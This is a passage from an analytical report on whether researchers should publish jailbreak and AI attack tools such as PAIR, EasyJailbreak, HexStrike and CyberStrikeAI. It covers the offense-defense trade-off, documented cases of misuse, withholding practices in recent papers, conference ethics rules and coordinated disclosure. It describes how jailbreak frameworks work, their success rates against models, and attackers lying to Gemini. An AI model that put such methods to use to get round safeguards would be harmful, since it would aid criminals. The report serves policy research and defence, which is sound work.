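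Missing code also causes problems for researchers who test defences. If a team tested a new defence against the longest attack in the study and had only the paper to work from, their copy of the attack might succeed about half as often as the original even without the defence.

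## Do published attack tools help defenders more than attackers?

Researchers who release attack code usually argue that defenders need it more than attackers do. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that security teams are so busy sorting through alerts, dealing with break-ins and maintaining their systems that they rarely have time to rebuild an attack from a paper. Criminals, however, "will always make time to re-implement attacks for nefarious gains". If researchers publish only a description, criminals may have a working copy before defenders do.

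Lent and colleagues checked 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language software and found no usable code for 36% of them. Some authors had published none, and others linked to an empty repository or a broken page. The study doesn't measure how long attackers or defenders take to rebuild an attack, so the claim that defenders are slower rests on experience from ordinary computer security. *Jailbreak Foundry* showed that AI agents can now rebuild many jailbreaks in about half an hour. That saves time for both sides, so releasing the code of a simple attack probably matters less to both than it did in 2024.

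Developers can also train models on stored attacks. Chao and colleagues expect their collection of prompts to lead to safer models, because fine-tuning a model on jailbreaks (training it further on examples of them) is a promising way to make it resist them. They cite earlier research that did this but don't test the method on their own collection.

Releasing an attack also lets outsiders check claims about it. If a company says its model resists an attack that nobody else has, nobody outside the company can test that claim. Computer security researchers have largely rejected "security through obscurity", the practice of relying on attackers not to find out about a weakness. Lent and colleagues explain that such secrets are hard to keep and create a false sense of safety.

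Chao and colleagues give two reasons why releasing their prompts and answers should do little harm. First, the code for most jailbreaks was already public, so criminals could already produce prompts like these. Second, language models learn from the web, so people can find most of the information in the answers with a search engine.

The argument that search engines already offer similar information is convincing for the stored answers, which cover 100 fixed requests and mostly stop after about 100 words. It is less convincing for an attack package, which works with any request the user enters. The argument also gets weaker as models improve. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a recent jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A search engine can find a page about hacking, but it can't adapt the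 instructions to a particular target.

### The case against release

Packaging an attack lowers the skill needed to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that code is most useful to less capable people, because experts can write their own after reading the paper. They place the people who gain most from any publication in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

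Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a jailbreak described in a paper. Fifty could rebuild it from the paper, another 250 could only run a released package, and 700 could do neither. Releasing the package then adds 250 possible attackers. If coding agents let 200 of those 250 rebuild the attack from the paper, the package adds only 50.

But AI systems can also help some of the other 700 use the package by explaining its documentation to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a user, probably the Chinese hacking group APT41, who several times gave Google's Gemini the instruction page of an open-source tool and asked for an explanation and examples.

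Another objection is that developers can't fix a model the way they fix ordinary software. Lent and colleagues note that a weakness may come from the model's training, and that retraining can cost too much. Their example is LAION-5B, a dataset that turned out to contain images of child sexual abuse. Its owners took it offline, but that didn't change the models already trained on it, so each developer had to retrain or accept the risk.

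Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic and say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google disagrees and has said such fixes take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

Their own evidence suggests that fixing one jailbreak is much easier than fixing the weakness behind it. Research by one of them combined simple techniques that were already public and found, in two of four leading models, tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Publication clearly helped the attacker, who in this case was a safety researcher. But withholding one more technique would have made little difference, because the public ones were enough.

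The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't recall the old one, because people have downloaded it and run their own copies. OpenAI may have blocked the most popular template from Jailbreak Chat on its own models, but anyone who kept the old version of Vicuna can still use the template on it.

### When publishing favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a determined person could build one. Like many of OpenAI's critics, they borrowed their reasoning from computer security.

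That reasoning works well for software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe show that the reasoning works less well in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. Publication helps defenders even less with nuclear weapons, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better protection against a bomb.

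Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the locks than to the software. In their example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice all the time, and no patch can stop them from doing so. They therefore tentatively argue that publishing AI research will make misuse worse "in a significant fraction of cases". They consider only security, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

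In their framework, publishing helps attackers more if they wouldn't otherwise have the knowledge and are able to use it. It helps defenders more if they would also have lacked the knowledge, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if that solution is effective and easy to spread.

A company can respond to a jailbreak much as it would to a software flaw in its website, by quickly changing its own model. But once the model has written a phishing email, the defence depends on the person who opens it, as it does with a faked voice.

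### The conditions applied to PAIR

One of the attacks in EasyJailbreak is PAIR, which rewrites prompts. The PAIR paper came out in October 2023, some months before the package. A skilled attacker could have rebuilt the attack from the paper, and other people would probably have had the same idea before long.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may discover things for themselves, but they reject the excuses that another team would have published the same work anyway and that a paper adds little to what is already public. If every team reasons like this, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, the fact that most jailbreak code was already public is a poor reason to release more.

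Attackers can use PAIR without much trouble. In JailbreakBench, it took an average of 51 queries per request against GPT-4 and worked on 34% of requests. But a successful attack only produces text, and the attacker still has to commit the crime. Producing the text is a large part of the work for a phishing email but a small part for most physical crimes.

Large AI companies employ people who could have invented PAIR, so they learn little from the package. It is more useful to a small firm that builds a customer service chatbot on somebody else's model. Such a firm may have nobody who reads jailbreak papers, but it can still run the attack with the package.

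Partial defences against PAIR exist. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR's successful prompts against Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and has a classifier inspect what remains. The attack success rate fell from 69% to 0% on Vicuna, from 71% to 2% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 1% on GPT-4. An attacker who designed new prompts around the defence would probably do better. The defences they tested didn't make Vicuna or Llama-2 refuse many more harmless requests, but some of them slowed the models down considerably.

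A company that hosts a model can add such a defence once for all its users. Whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to include the defence, and someone who wants harmful answers will leave it out.

Judged by these conditions, packaging PAIR probably helps defenders of hosted models more than it helps attackers, provided the companies act on what they learn. For open models the conditions favour attackers, but the harm may still be small, because someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to stop refusing and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

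Researchers can try to help defenders by releasing defences along with an attack, but attackers can study those too. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this problem with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and can also detect them. When its creators removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of a public detector can do the same filtering before sending anything out.

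### HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI

The best-documented cases of misuse involve tools such as HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI, which use AI models to attack computers. PyRIT, garak and EasyJailbreak attack the AI models themselves. Both kinds of tools are public, and their developers say they are for security testing, but a case involving HexStrike doesn't show that anyone has misused a jailbreak package.

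HexStrike lets AI agents run more than 150 existing security programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*, a user can type something as vague as "exploit NetScaler", and the software turns it into a series of technical steps. NetScaler is networking equipment from Citrix, which disclosed three flaws in it in late August 2025.

Within days, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) warned that criminals were trying to use HexStrike on these flaws. Its summary mentions attackers leaving webshells, small programs for controlling a server remotely. A longer version on the technology company WWT's site is worded more cautiously. Check Point had seen criminals discussing HexStrike on underground forums in the 12 hours after Citrix's announcement,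 and it reproduced a post whose author claimed to have succeeded.

Other accounts repeated this, some with more certainty. The Hacker News (2025) presented the claims only as claims, and wrote that some people were offering others access to "seemingly vulnerable" systems. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* described those systems as compromised. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that HexStrike caused "real-world security breaches". All of these accounts seem to rely on Check Point's reading of the forums, so together they are no stronger as evidence than that one observation.

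HexStrike was popular, with more than 1,800 stars and 400 copies on GitHub about a month after its release, according to Daily Security Review. Those numbers include professional testers, students and people who were only curious, so nobody can tell from them how many were criminals.

Better evidence came in February 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, had asked Gemini to analyse possible ways into specific American targets. In one case the user claimed to be a security researcher trying out HexStrike. Google observed this on its own service, so the evidence doesn't depend on a criminal's boast. But Google thinks the user made up the scenario, so the group may not have run HexStrike at all, and Google's account of the case doesn't mention a break-in.

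CyberStrikeAI comes closest to a confirmed case. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reports that a small group, or possibly one person, broke into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries in five weeks. According to Amazon, the intruders used commercial AI services and exploited simple passwords and sign-ins with no second check. Amazon said an operation on this scale would have needed a larger and more skilled team without AI.

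Amazon also shared an internet address that the attacker had used. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the company, which monitors internet traffic, looked up the address and found a server identifying itself as CyberStrikeAI. The company's traffic records also showed the address communicating with a FortiGate firewall, the type the attacker was breaking into. Team Cymru last saw the software there on 30 January, during the five-week campaign.

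Two organisations working from different data had therefore linked a public AI attack tool to a real attacker. The published evidence doesn't quite establish The Hacker News's (2026) claim that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks. It shows that the tool was on the attacker's server and that the server was in contact with a target, but not which program the attacker used to break in. Exploiting weak passwords doesn't require sophisticated software, and CyberStrikeAI is largely a way of running more than 100 tools that an attacker could have used separately.

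The address was one of 21 where Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI running between 20 January and 26 February 2026. The company expects criminals and state-backed groups to adopt the tool quickly. But a server a tester set up for legitimate work would look the same in this data, so the other 20 addresses are evidence that the software was used, but not that it was used in attacks.

Academic researchers publish similar tools. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers that present AI agents for breaking into computers. Of these papers, 39% came with their code, and another 11% printed the prompts without the full code. In explaining who would benefit, 39 papers cited a shortage of human testers or making security testing more widely available, while only eight mentioned preparing defenders.

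Few of these papers give defenders much help. Happe and Cito found that 31% offer any advice on protecting a system, and most of that advice is general, such as hardening the system. Only 7% include measures aimed specifically at AI attackers. Authors who released code or prompts were somewhat more likely to offer advice or another countermeasure (41%) than those who didn't (26%), but with 27 papers in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

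### Criminals who jailbreak models

Criminals jailbreak commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Xanthorox, an underground service, ran on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software, though its sellers claimed to have their own AI model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks, but this evidence is weaker than Google's because it is secondhand.

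None of this shows where the jailbreaks came from. A criminal could have taken them from a published package, copied them from a forum or found them by trial and error. The state-backed groups in Google's report often simply lied about who they were. APT31, for example, claimed to be doing security research, which required no attack framework. If a cover story often works, a package that automates thousands of attempts adds less danger than its success rates suggest.

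Google can only see what people do with its own services. Someone who runs EasyJailbreak against a downloaded model sends nothing to any AI company, so a report like Google's would not include them. The lack of a confirmed case in these accounts is therefore reassuring about hosted models but is almost no evidence about open ones.

### What happens after a software flaw becomes public

One argument against releasing attack tools is that attackers act quickly on public information about ordinary software. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which the security company Rapid7 found that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

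This figure covers only the flaws that attackers widely exploited. If companies disclosed 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers widely exploited 50 of them, 28 within a day, the figure would be 56%, even though attackers did not widely exploit the other 950. It also measures time from when the flaw was disclosed, which may be before or after anyone publishes code to exploit it. To learn what effect publishing the code has, researchers would have to compare flaws that had public code with similar flaws that did not.

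Attackers can probably use published jailbreaks against AI models as quickly as they use published exploits against other software. Someone who copies a working jailbreak can try it within minutes, whereas an attacker often has to adapt exploit code to each target.

The comparison with software works less well for delays in defending. After a software company releases a patch, its customers may take weeks to install it, and attackers use that time. Customers of a hosted AI model don't have to install anything, so the only delay is the time the company takes to make the fix. An open model is more like software that is never updated. A software patch also usually removes the flaw permanently, while a fix for one jailbreak may fail against a reworded version.

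Jailbreaks also differ from software exploits in the harm they do. A successful exploit gives the attacker control of somebody's computer, which is usually harmful in itself, while the answer obtained from a jailbreak may be wrong, useless or available elsewhere. Researchers therefore can't compare the harm from the two by counting successful attacks.

### Who uses released attacks for defence?

Microsoft has built PyRIT into its products for testing models, NVIDIA has done the same with garak, and Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the early users of JailbreakBench's material. This is good evidence that defenders use what researchers publish, and their use is better documented than criminal use of the same packages. But it doesn't show whether defenders fix the problems their tests find, and testing doesn't make a model safer unless someone does.

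There are signs that developers make their models more resistant to published attacks. JailbreakBench's GCG prompts soon lost most of their effect on GPT-3.5, and the rebuilt attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* worked far less often on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-4o. Only OpenAI could say whether these improvements came from using the published attacks or from better general safety training.

Microsoft is a clearer example, since it used entries from the first phase of its email contest to prepare its defences for the second. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Google also used the activity of the groups it caught to improve Gemini and the classifiers around it.

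In both cases the company had the attacks before the public did, if the public got them at all. This weakens the argument that researchers must publish attacks so that developers can train on them, since researchers could send the attacks to developers privately. Public release matters more to people who would never receive a private copy, such as academics testing a new defence, small firms, and anyone protecting a product built on an open model.

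### What would a study have to compare?

A study of this question would need to compare similar attacks that researchers released in different ways. Existing releases are a poor basis for this comparison because researchers are probably more likely to hold back an attack they consider dangerous. The released attacks might therefore lead to less harm than the ones held back would have, even if releasing them was a mistake.

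One solution would be for teams that already planned to publish a package to let a lottery decide whether it came out with the paper or six months later. Developers would receive each attack on the same day either way, so any difference between the groups would come from public release and not from the developers' head start.

During those six months, the researchers would have to measure how much the tools helped attackers and how much they helped defenders. Model providers could search their logs for each attack and estimate how many users were trying to do harm. Independent testers could measure how often each attack still worked, using new prompts as well as the original ones, because a company might have blocked only the originals. The study should also count how many smaller companies tested their products, since they are likely to gain the most from a package.

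Logs would miss attacks on downloaded models. To study those, researchers could run an experiment with volunteers of different skill levels. Some would get only the paper, others would also get the package, and all would have the same coding agent. Their goal could be harmless, such as making a model output the phrase used in HackAPrompt. A second experiment could give the same materials to teams defending a product and have outsiders attack it a month later.

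Even then, the results would be hard to weigh against each other. Suppose the package raises the share of beginners who succeed from 10% to 40%, and lowers the attack's success rate against the defended products from 50% to 20%. Both changes are 30 percentage points, but they could have very different effects on the number of people harmed. To compare those effects, researchers would need to know how many beginners want to do harm, how many people use the defended products, and what successful attackers do with the answers they get. Model providers hold much of that information, so outside researchers couldn't do the study without their help.

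## What do authors hold back, and what do conferences require?

Without such a study, researchers who publish an attack have to guess how much their material would help attackers. Some compromise by leaving out the prompts, publishing only the code that measures the results, encrypting the logs, making people apply for access, or sharing the files only with researchers who ask.

All of these compromises require somebody to decide who sees the material, and they usually make the results harder to check. Three attack papers from 2026 are examples.

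### Leaving out the prompts

*ADVERSA*, which tested three models over 15 conversations, omits the prompts that its attacking model wrote. Its author, Owiredu-Ashley, argues that other papers already describe the general approaches, and that the exact wording could help attackers without doing much for research. Withholding the prompts stops people from copying a working jailbreak from the paper into a chat window.

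But the paper also lists the attacking model among its releases. The model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, trained further to write attacks instead of refusing. Someone with the model can use it to write new prompts, so withholding the old ones protects much less than it seems to. The main obstacle is probably the hardware, since Owiredu-Ashley ran the model on four high-end graphics processors.

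Owiredu-Ashley also withheld two of the five goals, which makes the results harder to check. The judges scored each answer against its goal, so outsiders can't properly rescore the six conversations that used the withheld goals. All four successful jailbreaks involved published goals, so outsiders can check every success the paper claims. But they can't check whether the judges missed a success in those six conversations, which would raise the reported rate of 4 in 15 (27%).

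### Sharing on request

Researchers who want to replicate *ADVERSA* can ask Owiredu-Ashley for the full material. Summaries of the two withheld goals are available to "verified AI safety researchers". The paper doesn't explain how the author would verify anyone, or what recipients may do with the files.

One person therefore makes every decision, without published rules, and a recipient could pass the material on. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the author keeps the files and answers email. Checking institutional affiliation would be simple, but it could shut out independent researchers such as Owiredu-Ashley.

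Sharing on request lets an author refuse someone who clearly intends harm. It works best when few people ask, because an author who got 500 requests would have trouble checking them all.

### Publishing only the evaluation

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study an attack on AI agents that search the web and write reports. They withheld the misleading documents written for the attack, the scripts for producing more, and the tools for putting them where an agent would find them. They released the overall results, a defence, and the code that measures the damage. Their appendix includes prompt templates only in abstracted form.

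Withholding the documents keeps back the parts that would save an attacker the most work. The authors decide once for everybody, so nobody has to apply for access, and the documents can leak only if someone gets them from the team.

Without the documents, readers can run the measuring code but have nothing to measure. For example, Pan and colleagues report that their defence cut the damage score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten queries. A reader would need the same documents to repeat that comparison. They could write new ones from the templates, but if the scores came out differently, they wouldn't know whether the defence or the documents caused the difference. Readers also can't rescore the original results from the published averages.

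A developer who only wants to protect a product loses much less, since anyone can install the published defence. This kind of release therefore works better for people who are willing to trust the paper than for people who want to test it. Such a release may also only delay attackers, because AI agents can already rebuild many published attacks from their descriptions.

### Encrypting the answers

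Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, present a jailbreak framework called UniAttack. They released its code and templates, with placeholders in place of the harmful requests. They put the prompts they sent and the models' answers in an encrypted archive and gave the password only to the paper's reviewers.

Replacing the harmful requests with placeholders keeps offensive text out of the templates but doesn't make them hard to use. Jailbreak templates normally have a gap for the request, and the UniAttack repository also contains harmful requests from AdvBench, which was already public.

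The encryption works better. Anyone can download the archive, but the public version of the paper leaves the password blank. Wang and colleagues had printed the password in the reviewers' appendix, so they had to remember to remove it before sharing the paper more widely. They can't withdraw it from people who already have it. If a reviewer leaked the password, anyone who had downloaded the archive could open it.

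Reviewers can read the answers and judge whether each attack succeeded, but outsiders can only rerun the attack, possibly on models that have changed since. The team has therefore restricted access to the answers, the most useful material for checking the paper, while releasing the templates, which are the most useful for attacking a model. There is still a case for this choice, since the answers may contain harmful text and the templates alone don't.

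### Gated access

Gated access lets people get the files if they apply, identify themselves or accept conditions. On Hugging Face, for example, the owner of a dataset can require visitors to log in and agree to terms before they download it. The owner has a record of who downloaded the dataset, and everyone can read the rules in advance, which is an improvement on private email.

People can pass the data on even if the terms forbid it, and the owner will usually learn of a leak only when a copy turns up elsewhere. People can also lie on the form, much as APT31 hackers lied to Google's Gemini.

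An owner who wants to prevent copying has to keep the attacks private and run the tests for other people. Gray Swan does this with the selected attacks from its later contest. This protects the attacks better from copying, but outsiders have to trust Gray Swan's scores.

Restricting access also means deciding who should get it. Happe and Cito discuss this problem for AI companies, which might limit their models' hacking abilities to approved users. They consider such limits a useful defence but warn that dividing people into those with access and those without raises questions of fairness. The same applies to attack data, since a large company's security team will probably get approval more easily than a student.

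### How 54 papers handled release

Few authors explain their choices as fully as these three teams. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers, dated 2023 to 2026, on AI agents that break into computers. They found 35 of them in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and added 19 preprints by following citations to two early papers. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice and programs that only write exploits. Their results may therefore not hold for papers on jailbreaks.

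Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven criteria, such as whether it discusses misuse and whether it advises defenders. They based these criteria on the 2026 rules of security conferences and on the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. For most criteria, a paper could get full credit, partial credit or none.

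Happe scored all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the same papers, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement. This check is useful, but having two people score the papers independently would have been a stronger one.

Happe and Cito found that 31 papers (57%) recognise that the work has a dual use, but only eight (15%) report a concrete mitigation. They counted a mitigation as concrete if the authors reported a flaw to the vendor, withheld or restricted their code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers rather than general advice.

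| What the authors did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed offensive prompts but did not publish the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention whether the code was available | 23 | 43% |

Withholding was the only concrete mitigation in four of the eight papers that had one. These four papers, shown in the third row, were all preprints.

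The 23 papers that don't mention availability are hard to interpret. Their authors may have held the code back because it was dangerous, or they may never have got round to publishing it. Some may have put it online without mentioning it, which the audit would miss because it covers only what the papers contain.

Happe and Cito test how much this matters by assuming that all 23 teams withheld their code to prevent misuse. They also count general advice as a mitigation, and treat any team that protected its own laboratory as having recognised the danger. On those assumptions, 52 papers recognise dual use and 38 do something about it, so the ratio between the two groups falls from about 4:1 to 1.4:1.

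The assumption about the 23 teams is too generous, though. The audit's figures imply that 14 of those papers never mention dual use, and authors who were withholding code for safety would probably have said something about the danger. The true ratio is likely to be much closer to 4:1 if only concrete mitigations count. If general advice counts too, 18 papers (33%) offer some protection, which makes the ratio a little under 2:1. (One of the paper's tables gives 17, but its own subtotals add up to 18.)

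In 49 of the papers (91%), the authors describe at least one precaution they took in their own experiments, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its commands. These protect the laboratory and the computers in the test, but someone who downloads the agent can remove the precautions.

Only two papers mention that the agent will become more dangerous as language models improve. This is a serious omission when authors decide whether to release code. A user can connect the same code to a newer model that is better at hacking, and the team can't take back an agent that was fairly harmless when they released it.

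### How 80 papers on language software did

Lent and colleagues audited an earlier and broader group of papers. They searched the ACL Anthology, an online collection of research on language technology, for peer-reviewed work on attacks and defences from 2019 to 2024. They chose 80 papers and looked for any discussion of ethics, first in an ethics section and then in the rest of the text.

They found none in 41 of the papers (51%). Misuse came up in 37%, most often in papers on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. None of the papers reported that the authors had told a developer about the attack before publishing it.

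Some authors claimed that their research carried no risk. Most of them had developed a defence, and a few thought that nobody could misuse it. But another team warned that attackers could study its own defence to find a way round it.

The 37% for misuse can't be compared directly with Happe and Cito's 57% for dual use, so the figures don't show that authors became more careful over time. An agent that breaks into computers is more obviously dangerous than an attack that fools a text classifier, and many of the 80 papers tested models, such as BERT, that were no longer state of the art. The two teams also defined their categories differently.

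The audits also treat missing code in opposite ways. Lent and colleagues count it as a failure because they think defenders need the code. Happe and Cito count it as a mitigation if the authors withheld the code for security reasons.

The two teams are closer in what they recommend. Lent and colleagues advise authors to release working code when appropriate and otherwise to explain in the paper why they haven't. They add that authors who consider their code too dangerous to publish should ask whether to publish the attack at all. People who only download the material rarely see the paper's explanation, since few of the benchmark repositories Chu and colleagues studied included any ethical guidance.

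### What security conferences require

Computer security researchers publish much of their best work at four conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Acceptance matters a great deal to academic careers, so the organisers have influence over what authors do.

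For its August 2026 symposium, USENIX required every paper to have two appendices of up to one page each. In "Ethical Considerations", authors had to analyse how the research could affect different groups of people, or justify another approach. In "Open Science", they had to list everything needed to evaluate the paper and explain how reviewers could get it. Authors also had to confirm that they believed their research and their plans after publication were ethical. For an attack paper, those plans would include releasing the code.

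The organisers could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or even wrongly named.

The table shows how Happe and Cito read the four conferences' 2026 ethics rules. "Conditional" means that a rule applies only to some papers or that the organisers encourage authors to follow it.

| Requirement | USENIX Security | S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | yes | yes | conditional | conditional |
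| Analysis of who is affected | yes | no | conditional | no |
| Benefits and harms | yes | conditional | conditional | yes |
| Mitigations | yes | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Dual use or misuse | conditional | no | conditional | no |
| Review by an ethics board | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Advance notice to vendors | conditional | conditional | conditional | conditional |
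| Organisers may reject papers that don't comply | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Of the four conferences, USENIX has the most detailed rules. Authors must weigh the harms, explain why they went ahead, and describe their mitigations. If they have no mitigations, they must list the remaining risks. CCS refers its authors to the USENIX guidelines.

None of the four conferences requires every author to discuss dual use, although authors who weigh benefits against harms would find the topic hard to avoid. The NDSS rule comes closest to addressing release directly. It requires authors to "proactively anticipate and address potential negative consequences" of publishing their research as well as of carrying it out.

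Ethics board review is of limited help because university boards mainly exist to protect people who take part in research, and an attack on a language model usually has no participants. Wang and colleagues report that their university's review office told them they didn't need approval, and Owiredu-Ashley reached the same conclusion about *ADVERSA*. CCS tells authors that a board's approval is neither strictly necessary nor always enough, so they have to think through the consequences themselves.

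Research on language technology had weaker rules, at least until recently. Lent and colleagues wrote in 2025 that strict ethics requirements were not yet the norm in that field. A team with a new jailbreak could often avoid the stricter rules by submitting its paper to a language technology conference instead.

### Would the rules change what authors do?

Most of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit would have failed the 2026 rules. Only 20 (37%) have the separate ethics section that USENIX and S&P require, and only four (7%) weigh the harms and benefits and explain the decision to go ahead.

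Blaming the authors for this would be unfair, because most wrote their papers before the rules existed and many published at other conferences or only as preprints. Happe and Cito therefore treat the results as a baseline for comparison with papers written under the new rules.

Happe and Cito expect the rules to make only a limited difference. Authors can satisfy most of the requirements by writing about possible harm, and many of the 54 teams already did that without preventing any. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask more specific questions, such as what authors did to stop misuse and what harm they are prepared to accept, and to ask explicitly about disclosure and help for defenders.

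Their pessimism is plausible but untested. Writing an ethics appendix might lead some authors to change their plans, but an audit of the finished papers would show only what they released. A better test would compare what authors intended to release before writing the appendix with what they released afterwards.

### When sharing could cause harm

USENIX also requires authors to share their research artifacts, which include code, scripts and datasets. For an attack paper, this requirement can conflict with the duty to limit harm, and authors must address the conflict in the Open Science appendix.

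In 2026 USENIX required authors to make the materials available when they submitted the paper, and reviewers used them to evaluate it. USENIX accepted some reasons for not sharing, including a licence that didn't allow it and the need "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". The call for artifacts also mentions ethical concerns, and USENIX gives the example of a zero-day exploit, which is code that attacks a flaw the vendor hasn't yet fixed.

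An author who wanted to hold something back had to do two things:

- explain in the appendix what was missing and why
- share everything else, publicly and permanently

Authors who weren't sure whether their reason for not sharing materials was good enough could ask the organisers beforehand. If they accepted a place at the conference and then didn't share their materials, the organisers would reject the paper unless they had a satisfactory reason. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, this applied even to papers already conditionally accepted.

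The exception for attacks without a deployed defence works well for ordinary software, because authors can publish an exploit once customers have installed the patch. Jailbreaks seldom have such a clear end point, so an author could argue years later that the defences are still not in place. USENIX sets no deadline in its call for when a withheld attack must be released.

If Pan and colleagues had submitted *FORGE* to USENIX, their misleading documents would clearly have counted as material that reviewers need, since the results depend on them. The team could have argued for withholding the documents because few agents had a defence yet, and it had already prepared most of the other material for release. But the paper also presents a defence that developers can install without retraining a model. Once the main developers had installed it, the argument for withholding the documents would be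 much weaker.

Sharing on request would have worked badly under these rules because reviewers at USENIX don't know who the authors are and so can't email them for the files. With an encrypted archive, reviewers can download the files from an anonymous link and find the password in the submission, which they have to keep confidential. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues chose encryption, since they wrote their appendix to meet a similar open-science policy at CCS.

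What should happen to the archive after the paper is accepted is less clear. USENIX requires authors to explain why they can't share something during review "or after publication", which suggests that they may show material to reviewers and keep it from the public. But it also accepts papers on the condition that anything provided at submission stays publicly available. A downloadable archive that nobody can open meets that condition only technically.

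A committee confirms that the materials are available at the link in the final paper, and USENIX encourages authors to have them tested as well. Reviewers assess harm by reading the authors' analysis and deciding whether it is convincing. This is harder than checking a link, because reviewers can't easily tell whether an attack will be misused.

USENIX's preliminary call for its 2027 symposium still requires the Open Science appendix but now only recommends the one on ethics. It also gives authors three extra days after the paper deadline to submit their materials. If the final rules are the same, authors will have to explain why they withhold an attack but can release one without an appendix on the harm it might do. Happe and Cito described conference ethics rules as becoming firm policy, but this change loosens the most detailed set of them.

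Conferences also have little control over what authors release elsewhere. USENIX lets authors post a preprint and give talks while their paper is under review, so an attack can be public months before anyone has evaluated its ethics appendix. If the conference then rejects the paper, the preprint and the code can stay online. The maintainers of packages such as garak and PyRIT don't need a conference's approval to add an attack.

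## Who should be told about an attack before it is released?

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell the company that makes it (the vendor) before they tell the public. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the vendor time to repair the flaw before criminals learn about it. For ordinary software, the process has five steps.

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor in private, with enough detail to reproduce it.
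2. The vendor confirms that the flaw exists and works out which versions have it.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo, a period during which neither of them publishes the details.
4. The vendor repairs the flaw and sends customers a patch.
5. The researcher, the vendor or both publish an account of the flaw, with advice on how to remove it.

The embargo needs an end date, because a vendor that could delay publication indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. The company aims to share the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch comes out. For attacks on language models, Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the people affected 60 to 90 days before publication.

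When a flaw has no obvious vendor, or has dozens, the researcher can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has accepted reports since 1988 and warned network operators about SATAN in 1995. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review reports that arrive through their website, VINCE, and contact the affected vendors if a report deserves action. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE number, a shared public identifier.

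Unlike those whose papers Lent and colleagues audited, some AI researchers have reported telling the affected company about an attack before releasing it. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of a commercial language model. They told OpenAI and published their paper only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to report

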